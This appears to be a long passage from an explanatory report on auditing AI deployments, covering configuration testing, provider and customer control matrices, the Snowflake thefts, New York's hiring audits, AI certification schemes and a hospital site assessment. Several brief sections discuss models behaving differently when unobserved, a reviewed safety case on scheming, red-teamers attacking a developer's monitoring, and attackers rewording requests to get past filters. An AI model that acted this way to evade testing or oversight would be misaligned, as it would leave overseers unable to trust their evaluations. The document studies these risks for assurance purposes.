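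Attackers violate the assumption more seriously, because they learn from failed attempts. Three thousand failed attacks are therefore weak evidence about the next attack by somebody who has studied them. Attackers also choose their configuration. Once they learn that one route is weak, its share of the attacks grows, and the w(c) an auditor measured last month no longer applies. For deliberate misuse, the failure rate of the weakest configuration an attacker can reach matters more than the average across configurations.

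The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, warns that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, a test site and a live site with identical settings on paper could have different failure rates.

### Ten settings, 1,024 configurations

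Ten settings that can each be on or off give 2^10 = 1,024 configurations. At 300 trials each, an auditor would need more than 300,000 trials. Software testers can shorten such lists with a covering array. For pairs, this is a set of configurations in which any two settings appear at least once in each of their four combinations: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on.

Six configurations are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two of ten settings. In the first, every setting is off. Across the other five, each setting is on in exactly three, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two settings are therefore on together at least once, since three plus three is more than five, and each is on at least once without the other, since their sets of three differ.

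Here are three of the ten settings for an imaginary hospital assistant in such an array:

| Configuration | Can send drug orders | Approves repeat orders automatically | Reads patients' emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | On | Off | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |
| 5 | Off | On | On |
| 6 | Off | On | Off |

The six configurations cover every pair, and all six might pass. But the auditor would never have tested the combination with all three settings on, which could let somebody who writes an email in a patient's name obtain drugs without any doctor seeing the order. Any three on/off settings have eight combinations, so six configurations must miss at least two of them.

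Testing every pair of settings catches many of the failures in ordinary software. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, about 40% of failures depended on a single value and another 30% on two, while almost 90% depended on three or fewer. Covering every three-way combination of ten settings takes only 13 tests, according to the magazine, so there is little reason to test only pairs.

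These figures may not hold for AI models. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, points out that the method assumes most failures involve only a few factors and doesn't predict how a model behaves when many change at once. One run per configuration is also too few. A faulty web server usually fails every time it receives the bad combination, but a model that fails on one request in 100 would pass a single test 99% of the time. Running 300 trials on each of the 13 configurations would take 3,900 trials.

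The guarantee also depends on how testers divide a system into settings, as *M³-Test* (2026) notes in a study of models that answer questions about images. A hospital's instructions may run to several pages, and if the auditor treats them as one setting that is either present or absent, the array covers almost none of their content.

Wiesbrock objects to the whole approach for AI because it ignores how often each case occurs. The objection is sound if a covering array is used to estimate R, since the chosen configurations may account for very little real use. It is weaker if the aim is to find dangerous combinations, because an auditor who discovers the problem with the emails has learned something important, however few hospitals use that set-up.

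### Controls that customers cannot change

An auditor can draw conclusions about an untested configuration only if they have a reason to think its failure rate is related to that of a tested one. One possible reason is that both configurations depend on the same control.

If a harm can happen only when a control fails, and the developer runs that control for everybody, the rate of that harm in any configuration can't be higher than the control's failure rate there. If that failure rate is also the same in every configuration, 3,000 trials of the control in plain chat without a failure lower the bound on R for that harm from 40% to 0.1% without further testing.

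Applying a test result from one configuration to others assumes that the failure rate is the same in all of them. This is plausible for a check that ignores what the customer sends. For example, when a developer compares an account with its list of approved customers, a hospital's system prompt does not affect the result. An auditor who has tested that check and confirmed that no request can bypass it can reasonably apply the finding to every customer on the same route.

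Test results for a classifier carry over less reliably. The developer might run the same classifier for the hospital and the bank, but it would read medical shorthand at the hospital and loan applications at the bank, and might make far more mistakes with one than the other. Trained refusals have the same weakness. The models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refused the same requests less often when tools were available.

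The auditor also has to check that customers can't change the control. An approved exemption for one bank, or a copy of the weights on a customer's own computers, makes the claim false for that customer. A shared control also limits only the harm it was built to stop, so the list of approved customers doesn't prevent a wrong dose.

### Settings that move risk in one direction

An auditor could also test the loosest configuration and apply the result to stricter ones. If tightening a setting never raises the failure rate, an upper bound on the loosest configuration's failure rate also holds for every stricter configuration. This is one reason to test models with their safeguards off.

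The argument is strongest for what a system can do. An agent that can only read the hospital's records can't corrupt them, whatever its instructions. But taking away a tool doesn't always remove the error. Without access to the pharmacy, the assistant may write the same wrong dose in a letter, and if nobody checks letters as carefully as orders, the patient may be worse off.

The evidence that test results carry over is much weaker for the model's behaviour. Studies by Gupta and colleagues and by Kaya found that encouragement to use tools and 4-bit compression each increased harmful behaviour in some models and reduced it in others. An auditor who assumed either direction would have been wrong about some models. Testing a setting at both ends of its range helps, but it can't rule out a worse result in between.

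People also adapt to stricter settings. If the bank makes its staff approve 500 harmless actions a day, they may stop reading before they click, and then the approval step catches less than it did when they saw ten a day.

The method can also fail by giving a bound that is true but too high to be useful. If a model without safeguards fails in 30% of trials, the auditor can promise customers only a failure rate of at most 30%, even if their filter stops nearly all failures.

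Sometimes an assessor only suspects that one environment is safer than another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, calculates how much confidence in a failure bound for one environment can come from failure-free operation in both. It uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with the assessor's prior beliefs. In one of the cases it considers, failure-free operation provides no confidence in the bound. Experience elsewhere is therefore no substitute for a justified belief about how the two environments compare.

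### Claims with conditions attached

An auditor who can't vouch for every configuration can state which ones a finding covers. Instead of "the model is safe", the auditor might write: "If the deployer uses this version, keeps the standard filter and gives the model no tool that changes records, then, with 95% confidence, at most one request in 1,000 leads to an unsafe answer." The auditor can test that limit under the stated conditions without access to the hospital deploying the model. The hospital can check that it meets those conditions without access to the model's internals.

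Makers of self-driving cars call such a set of conditions the *operational design domain*. It describes the circumstances in which a vehicle is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and traffic rules. The security firm Trail of Bits proposed using the idea for AI. In a response to a US government consultation, the firm recommended that audits measure a system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do in a defined context. For the hospital's assistant, the domain might specify the model version, the tools, the languages, the patients' ages and who approves an order.

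A list of permitted conditions isn't quite enough, because the proportions in which they occur also matter. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, all five classes of demand stayed within the permitted range, but the bound still rose fortyfold when their proportions changed. Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the description of a domain, in this case automatic trains, so that testers can draw cases in proportion to how often they occur. The hospital might similarly specify that no more than 5% of requests concern children. Estimating such figures for everything a doctor could type is likely to be harder than for weather and railway signals.

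A conditional claim also puts no limit on failures where its conditions aren't met. If 90% of use meets the conditions and the auditor bounds the failure rate there at 0.1%, the overall failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, because every use in the remaining 10% could fail. The claim benefits the individual customer, who can find out whether its own site meets the conditions.

This works only if the customer can check the conditions. A condition such as "appropriate human oversight" doesn't help the hospital, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the hospital meets it. If the conditions are very strict, the claim may be true, but hardly anyone can use it. Apple's published benchmarks, for instance, describe a version of its on-device model that outside developers can't get. The hardest fault to spot is a missing condition. If the auditor never thought about units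 of weight, a ward that records patients' weights in pounds could meet every condition on the list and still get the wrong doses.

### DeepMind's safety case

A real example shows how difficult these limits are to set. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind argued that the model wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and they describe their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

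DeepMind's main claim is conditional in form, since it concerns "AI model X in deployment Y", but the reviewers found that DeepMind had not properly defined X or Y. X could be the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. Y was "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Readers therefore couldn't tell which configurations the claim covered.

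The reviewers drew up their own description of the deployed system, with eleven components, including memory, access rights, monitors and the people who review the output. DeepMind's tests examined only one of these, the model itself, but the other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session. The tests also overlapped. Of eleven tests of whether the model understood its own situation, nine checked essentially whether it would notice that it had to change a configuration file. The reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests, and an assessor weighing them as independent evidence should do the same.

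The reviewers' objection about configuration management is the most relevant to carrying results over. Developers keep updating models between major releases. Unless somebody controls those changes and repeats the tests, the reviewers argue, evidence about version X guarantees nothing about a slightly changed version, X+δ. They cite the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which changed only configuration content but crashed 8.5 million Windows computers that had been running the company's software without trouble.

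DeepMind said its argument should hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers reply that DeepMind gave no measurable criteria for when the argument would stop holding, while its engineers were working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. They recommend tying a safety case to a model version, a deployment context and capability thresholds, and naming the changes that should trigger a new assessment. They also suggest limiting the safety claim to environments with specified oversight.

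The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't establish whether it had used the safety case to decide on a release or had meant it only as research. DeepMind may well control its changes carefully but not describe this in the paper. The objection therefore weakens the published argument but doesn't show that any later version of Gemini was dangerous. Most small updates probably do no harm, but someone still has to identify the harmful ones.

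Under the rule of three, 3,000 clean trials of the old version support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the developer repeats only 300 of them after an update, the new results alone support a bound of 1%, which is ten times weaker. To keep the 0.1% claim, the developer must either repeat all 3,000 trials or give a good reason why the update couldn't have affected the result. Repeating the trials isn't feasible for the gravest harms. Barrett and colleagues write that safety engineers typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause such harms, which would take about three billion clean trials of each version.

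## How audits in other industries divide provider and customer controls

Auditors in other industries routinely issue findings that hold only if the customer has its own controls in place. Companies have rented software and data storage from each other for decades, and auditors needed a way to report on a provider without visiting each of its customers. Accountants have the most developed method, which produces a SOC 2 report. Many hospitals and banks already ask their software suppliers for one.

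### How a SOC 2 report works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) designed the System and Organization Controls (SOC) family of reports. They are meant to help customers assess the risks of outsourcing a service, according to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*. For SOC 2, independent licensed accountants assess a company's information systems against AICPA's published criteria (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

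If the hospital buys its assistant from a software firm instead of building it, the firm's managers write a description of their system, including its software, staff, data and promises to customers. The auditor judges whether the description is fair, and the audit covers only what the description includes. If the firm sells a scheduling tool and a prescribing assistant but describes only the scheduling tool, the report is of no use to the hospital's pharmacists.

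Like the IAASB's reports on service organisations, a SOC 2 report can be Type 1, which covers only the design of controls, or Type 2, which also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. For Type 2, the auditor tests each control by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records or repeating a procedure. If the firm promises to remove departing employees' access within one working day, the auditor might check 25 of the 60 people who left that year and find that two kept their access for nine days.

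The auditor lists those two cases as exceptions, next to the control and the test, and managers usually add an explanation. The overall opinion can still be favourable if other controls made up for the lapse. A customer who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions, which may matter more to a hospital than to the firm's other customers.

The description also lists controls that customers have to operate for the provider's controls to achieve their purpose. Accountants call these *complementary user entity controls*, which is another name for complementary customer controls. For example, the firm can close the accounts of its own former staff, but only the hospital knows which doctors have left.

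The auditor does not test these customer controls but assumes that customers operate them, and says so in the opinion. A hospital that files the report without reading the list of customer controls has evidence about only the provider's part of the system, and may not realize that it is responsible for the rest.

Subcontractors complicate this further. If the software firm runs its product on AWS, its report can handle AWS's controls in one of two ways. Under the *inclusive method*, the description covers the relevant AWS controls and the auditor tests them, which requires AWS to cooperate. Under the much more common *carve-out method*, the firm names the service it buys and the controls it expects AWS to operate, but the auditor does not test those controls. The hospital then needs AWS's own report, which has its own list of things customers must do. Some of those fall to the software firm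 and some may fall to the hospital.

At the end of October 2026, AICPA published a draft revision of the criteria and invited comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). The accounting firm KPMG expects the revision to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Better criteria could make the evidence about providers' controls more useful, but customers' controls would still go untested unless the accountants also changed the method.

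### Matrices that give every requirement an owner

Two other schemes make the division harder to overlook. PCI DSS is the security standard that payment card companies impose on businesses that handle card data. When a customer asks, a service provider must state which of the standard's requirements it meets, which the customer must meet and which they share. Many providers answer with a responsibility matrix, a table with one row for each requirement.

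The shop that uses the provider must also show that it complies with PCI DSS. A large shop may need an outside assessor, while smaller ones usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Someone therefore has to assess the controls assigned to the customer, although a self-assessment isn't independent assurance.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, uses a similar matrix. Its established process distinguishes controls that the customer configures in the provider's product from those that require the customer to supply something of its own. Independent assessors test the provider's controls. Each agency then decides whether to authorise its own use of the service and takes responsibility for the remaining controls.

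That distinction would be useful for AI. The bank configures how strict a cloud provider's content filter is, so the provider could show the bank its current setting and warn it if that setting is weak. The hospital supplies its own approval step, and the provider may not know whether that step exists.

A matrix is least helpful where responsibility is shared. If the row for "monitoring for misuse" is marked "shared" without recording who reads the alerts, the developer and the bank can each assume the other does. A usable row would specify that the developer sends an alert within an hour and the bank's security desk answers it within four hours.

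### The Snowflake thefts

In 2024, criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, and tried to extort money from the victims. The attackers signed in to customers' accounts with stolen login details, many of them collected earlier by malicious software. They did not break into Snowflake's own corporate systems, according to *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion*, This Week Health's summary of findings by Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated.

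The accounts had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. CyberMaterial's *UNC5537 Attacks Snowflake Customers* (2024) adds that customers had not changed their passwords regularly or limited sign-ins to trusted locations. The earliest infection that Mandiant could link to any of the stolen login details dated from November 2020, so a thief may have had years to use an unchanged password.

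The number of victims is less certain than some headlines suggest. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* counts more than 160 compromised customers, including the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organisations had received a warning of *potential* exposure. The criminals gained more than $2 million, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

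Snowflake could have received a favourable SOC 2 report despite all of this. An auditor could have tested all of the company's own controls and correctly found no exceptions, because the missing controls were the customers' responsibility. Readers of the report would not have learned that so many customers had left them out.

Snowflake may also have been able to prevent the thefts. At the time, users enrolled in its multi-factor authentication individually, and administrators could not simply require it of everyone who signed in with a Snowflake password. Snowflake afterwards let administrators require it. Later in 2024, it made the requirement the default for users in new accounts and announced that it would phase out sign-ins with a password alone. These changes moved much of the control from the customers' side of the matrix to Snowflake's.

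Snowflake was able to count the accounts that had no multi-factor authentication. Before any theft occurs, AI developers can similarly count the customers who have never replaced an access key or who leave misuse alerts unanswered. A SOC 2 report ordinarily contains no such count, but an auditor who published one would show readers how common it is for customers to have the controls that the report assumes.

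### New York's hiring audits

New York City instead makes the deployer responsible for the audit. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though not as proof. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very low one can still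 comply.

#### Other employers' data

Many employers buy the same tool from one vendor, so an audit can combine their records. The city's rules allow an employer to rely on an audit built on other employers' data only if the employer gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead.

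Under the rule, an employer that already uses the tool can't rely entirely on other companies' results, but combining the data can hide the employer's own results. Suppose a large employer has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the tool selects half of each. A small employer has 100 of each, and the tool selects 50 men and 25 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's at the small employer is a worrying 0.5. Across both employers, the tool selects 550 of 1,100 men and 525 of 1,100 women, so the combined ratio is about 0.95. The small employer has met the condition for relying on the audit, even though the combined result doesn't show the disparity among its own applicants.

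Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They report opaque pooling of data, problematic uses of test data and measures that don't represent how employers use the tools. Missing information about applicants was another serious weakness. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If another 20 rejected applicants didn't state their sex and all were women, the ratio falls to 0.7. They found that missing data could often lower a tool's ratio below 0.8.

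#### Checking the checks

The same researchers found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found 13 audit reports. It pointed out that a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tool falls under the law.

The city's enforcement agency was supposed to look into such questions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the agency's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The agency had found one problem in the 32 published audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Agency staff had not followed their own review workbook or consulted the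 city's technology office. The complaints system didn't make up for this, since three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It is now expanding enforcement, including against AI-driven decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, warns them not to assume that a vendor-supplied audit complies with the law, which is probably the most practical lesson of Local Law 144 for deployers. Making the customer responsible gives it a reason to ask questions, but it may still rely on the vendor's audit for the answers.

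### Certificates for AI

Some existing AI schemes examine a company, others a set of controls, and others a particular agent, and a buyer can easily mistake one kind for another.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Accredited firms issue the certificate to the organisation. *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status* (2026), published by one such firm, AARC-360, describes the subject of certification as the applicant's AI management system. A developer, a software vendor or the hospital itself could apply.

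Synthesia, which sells software for making videos with AI-generated presenters, obtained the certificate in 2024. In *Audits, not essays*, its head of corporate affairs, Voica, argues that companies selling AI applications should submit to such audits instead of publishing essays on safety. He writes that corporate customers want audited controls that match their own policies. Certification also made Synthesia's sales process much faster, so the company benefits commercially when buyers accept the certificate.

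Voica's argument is convincing for procedures, since a certified company should know who handles an incident and where the records are. He also recounts how a few videos used for state disinformation got past Synthesia's moderation in 2022. A management system should help a company respond to such a failure and learn from it, but a customer can't tell from the certificate what share of bad videos the filter now catches.

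#### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI services. It is more like the responsibility matrices of PCI DSS and FedRAMP than a certificate, because it marks who should own each control, such as the cloud provider, the model's developer or the firm that builds the application. Providers can use it to describe their controls to customers, and customers can use it to find controls that no company has taken responsibility for. A provider's use of the catalogue doesn't by itself show that an outsider has tested its controls, so a customer should ask whether the provider filled it in alone.

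#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 applies to AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures agents, launched it in 2025. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that performs these audits, says that an outside auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. The agent's supplier then receives a certificate. Schellman (2026), another audit firm, reported when it joined the scheme that AIUC repeats its tests of the agent's behaviour every quarter.

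Of the three, this comes closest to examining what a deployer runs, but the customer still has to ask which configuration the auditors saw. Sensiba's first such audit was of Cresta, which sells an AI platform for customer service. If the bank bought Cresta's product, connected it to loan records and gave it the bank's own instructions, a certificate for Cresta's agent would not necessarily cover that configuration.

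AIUC also has an unusual number of roles, since it accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and insures against the failures. An insurer that has to pay claims has a good reason to test properly, but if it also earns money from certificates, it has a reason to issue them. Outsiders can't easily tell which incentive is stronger. ISO/IEC 42001 separates these roles more clearly, since the bodies that accredit certifiers don't sell the certificates.

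*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering in October 2026, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination of the company with AIUC-1 certification of the agent. Neither covers the other's subject well, so the pairing should close part of the gap, but the hospital still has to operate its own list of controls.

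### Who should do the assessing

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to using outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), calls this a critical gap and argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

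She proposes remedies that established audit professions already use: minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, defined criteria and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Assessors would also need to be free to report unwelcome findings.

Schellman would profit from such rules, and Fortune discloses that the firm sells the services the article discusses. Schellman says it was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 and the first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body. Desai also praises the new AICPA and AIUC offering, which her firm is well placed to sell. These interests don't make her wrong about the accord, but they are a reason to examine the accreditation she recommends more closely than her calls for disclosure, which would also burden her own firm.

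The argument for using specialist AI evaluators is that they can find faults other auditors might miss. When Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case, they noticed that nine of its eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing. An auditor without their expertise could have confirmed that DeepMind had run all eleven tests and recorded the results correctly, but missed this overlap. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring by attacking it for three weeks, which takes different skills from checking a sample of approvals.

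Accreditation also requires agreement on what a competent assessor must know, and there is little agreement on this for AI. *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, acknowledges that the lack of a comprehensive framework makes it hard to choose criteria. If governments required accreditation now, they might exclude small research groups that understand the models while admitting firms whose expertise is mainly in documentation.

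Research groups, however, often depend on developers for access to models, and they have no equivalent of the accounting profession's rules on conflicts of interest. New York's experience also suggests that procedure matters. The Comptroller's staff, who are government auditors rather than AI researchers, found 17 potential problems where an agency that ignored its own workbook had found one.

Desai accepts that AI assurance needs both accountants and researchers who study models, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. It makes sense to divide the work according to the claim being assessed. Accountants are well suited to checking whether the right people approved each release or whether the hospital removed former employees' access, while researchers should assess whether a model hides what it can do. A report that covers both kinds of claim should name who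 tested what, so that readers don't attribute one profession's work to the other.

### A sample list for an AI agent

An auditor could attach a list of complementary customer controls to a report on an AI agent, as accountants do in SOC 2 reports. The table shows what such a list might look like for the hospital. Each customer control is specific enough that the hospital, or an assessor who visits it, can answer yes or no to whether it is in place.

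| What the provider does | What the hospital must do | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the hospital as a customer | Give each person a separate login with multi-factor authentication, close it on the day they leave, and replace access keys on schedule | A thief with an old key looks like the hospital |
| Tests each model version before release | Stay on a named version until a named manager approves a change | Doctors rely on a version that nobody at the hospital has tried |
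| Trains the model to follow instructions | State in the system prompt which orders the agent may prepare and for whom; have a pharmacist approve every change | The agent guesses the rules |
| Returns tool requests in a fixed format | Make the hospital's software refuse any request outside a written list and any record except the current patient's | A mistaken or manipulated request reaches the pharmacy system |
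| Offers adjustable content filters | Record who loosened a filter, why, and when the exception expires | An exception made after one complaint becomes permanent |
| Sends alerts about suspected misuse | Keep somebody on duty to answer them, including at weekends | The alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads |
| Deletes content under zero data retention | Keep the hospital's own log of requests, tool calls and approvals for an agreed period | Nobody can reconstruct how a wrong order arose |
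| Supplies draft orders | Hold every order until a doctor has seen the drug, the dose and the patient's weight with its unit, even if the approval service fails | The draft becomes the prescription |
| Announces changes to the service | Have a named person read the notices and repeat the hospital's tests first | A new default replaces a setting that the hospital relied on |
| Can suspend an account | Practise switching the agent off and ordering drugs by hand | The ward can't stop the agent, or can't work without it |

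The list would need to be short enough for customers to use. A hospital given 200 items would probably just sign a form saying that it operates them all. The provider should also take over any control that most customers fail to operate, as Snowflake did with multi-factor authentication.

### Where the analogy breaks

Accountants can often test an automated control in ordinary software with very few examples, but a small sample is weak evidence about a model or filter that fails only some of the time. A filter that misses one harmful request in 100 would pass every one of 25 independent tests about 78% of the time. If it received 100,000 harmful requests a year, it would let through about 1,000.

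Auditors therefore need to adjust what they count as an exception when they test an AI model. When a former employee keeps access for nine days, managers can explain and correct the lapse. But a model that gives a bad answer in 1% of cases may be working as well as it did when the developer released it, so the auditor can call this an exception only if the control has a stated failure rate to compare it with.

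A matrix with separate rows also suggests that each party's controls work independently. That was largely true of Snowflake, where a customer could skip multi-factor authentication without changing how the provider's other defences worked. In an AI agent, the hospital's instructions and tools can change what the model refuses, so the hospital's controls can weaken the developer's.

The comparison is weaker still when someone is trying to defeat the control. The Snowflake thieves had passwords, but if an account had also required a code from a phone, retyping the password would not have produced it. Criminals can get around multi-factor authentication, but only with a different kind of attack. With an AI model, rewording the request may be enough. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time, and a person who learns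 from each refusal could do better. A new technique can spread for up to three months between AIUC's quarterly tests, and for up to a year between annual reports. A filter that worked all year can fail the following week because somebody has posted a new technique online, even if the provider and the hospital have followed every item on the list.

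## Testing safety controls at the deployer's site

A hospital could tick every item on a list of customer controls even if half of them don't work, so somebody has to examine the hospital's own system. Official guidance on how to do this is recent and leaves a lot open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took comments until October on a draft framework called TEVV-Athlon (NIST, 2026). UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, summarises it as a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own system. The British government's framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers every phase of a project, from planning to monitoring, and lets teams choose tests by type of system, use and risk, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025). The British framework is deliberately not a checklist. A hospital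 that wants an answer by spring needs more concrete guidance than either framework gives.

### A site assessment in six steps

The hospital's board might use the test results to decide whether to extend the prescribing assistant from two wards to all of them. Before testing starts, the assessor and the hospital should agree what the assessor may touch, what counts as a failure and who can stop the work. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, published in the AI Research Center's newsletter, tairc, adds that they should name the decision the results will inform and the person who will make it. Otherwise nobody may be responsible for acting on the report.

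| Step | What the assessor needs | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
| Record the live configuration | Access to the running system and the people who maintain it | A dated inventory of versions, instructions, tools, data sources, filters, retention, logging and approvals |
| Derive hazards from actual use | The inventory, a sample of real requests, interviews, past incidents | A ranked list of ways patients could come to harm, with the control that should prevent each |
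| Confirm the model and filters | The inventory, the developer's audit summary, the provider's records | "Matches", "doesn't match" or "can't confirm" for each component |
| Test each control, then the whole system | The hazard list, test cases, pass marks fixed in advance | Failure counts for each control and for the system |
| Follow the alerts | A list of alerts and the people who should receive them | The time from each test alert to an effective action |
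| Re-test after defined changes | The saved test cases, a list of changes that trigger a re-test | A renewed, amended or withdrawn conclusion |

The assessor should read the configuration from the running system, because design documents show only what was planned. On Bedrock, this means exporting the settings for every Region the hospital uses, capturing the system prompt as the software sends it, and checking what each tool's login can do. For example, a tool called "view orders" may use a login that can also change them. The usual mistake is to record the settings of the test copy or of one ward and assume that the rest match. If a provider won't disclose a component, tairc advises recording the gap as a limitation instead of making an assumption.

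To identify hazards, the assessor reads real requests, follows several orders from the ward to the pharmacy, and asks at each point what would happen if the output were wrong, late, missing or about another patient. The assessor may find nurses converting doses with a function designed for writing letters. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends matching the amount of testing and the pass marks to the relevant risks, and notes that routine use, as well as attacks, can cause harm. Assessors often make the mistake of stopping at a general list of AI risks, which would include "inaccurate output" but not the ward that records weights in pounds.

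Next, the assessor confirms that the hospital is using the model and filters it believes it has. The assessor can start with the version identifier in the provider's records, and can also send a few hundred prompts to the hospital's model and to a reference copy, with the same instructions for both, and compare the answers statistically. For a filter, the assessor sends sample text that the standard setting should block, and asks the provider in writing about exemptions. Models can misreport their own version, so asking the model is not enough. A name such as "latest" is not enough either, because it may refer to one model in March and a different one in May. For Claude on Bedrock, the confirmation has to come from AWS.

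Each control needs some test cases that it must stop and some that it must let through. For the approval step, the assessor might send one order without approval, one that a clerk has approved using a doctor's login, and one while the approval service is down. A control can appear to work because an earlier one blocked every test case, so the assessor should also test it without the earlier one.

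Testing controls one at a time can miss faults in the connections between them. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) put four checks around a small language model. The checks decided whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether the system had found enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. When the researchers left the checks intact but stopped passing the evidence to the release check, the accuracy of its decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. An assessor who tested each check separately, with the right inputs, could have passed all four. The researchers tested their own system, using single questions rather than an agent, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a hospital.

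For the whole-system test, a doctor requests a prescription for an invented patient with a realistic record, and the assessor follows the order into a copy of the pharmacy system. Every case needs several runs because results can vary between them. Voroshilov found that in some runs, but not in otherwise identical ones, an agent put up to fifty clients' addresses in one visible field, revealing the clients to each other.

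To test the alerts, the assessor triggers one at three on a Sunday morning, with the managers' agreement but without warning the staff on duty. The assessor then measures the time until someone suspends the agent or phones the ward. An assessor can easily make the mistake of stopping the clock when someone clicks "seen". The assessor should also ask how many false alerts the same person receives, since someone who gets fifty a night will probably stop reading them.

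Finally, the hospital and the assessor write down which changes will trigger a re-test. A new model version, tool or patient group might require the full set of cases, while an edited sentence in the system prompt might need only a shorter set. The hardest changes to catch are those nobody thinks of as changes, such as a provider's new default or a ward's new scales. A fixed date for the next full assessment limits how long such changes can go unnoticed.

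### Seventeen applications in Singapore

Singapore has tried part of this procedure on real applications. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. The ground rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) required that the application be live or about to go live, and that an outside party test the application itself, not only the model inside it or the deployer's procedures.

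The deployers chose which risks mattered. They most often chose inaccurate, incomplete or unreliable output, for 15 of the 17 applications, and chose security and inappropriate data disclosure for three each. Twelve applications had a person in the loop, but the published list of risks doesn't include that person overlooking an error. The pilot is therefore better evidence about testing an application's output than about testing the controls around the application.

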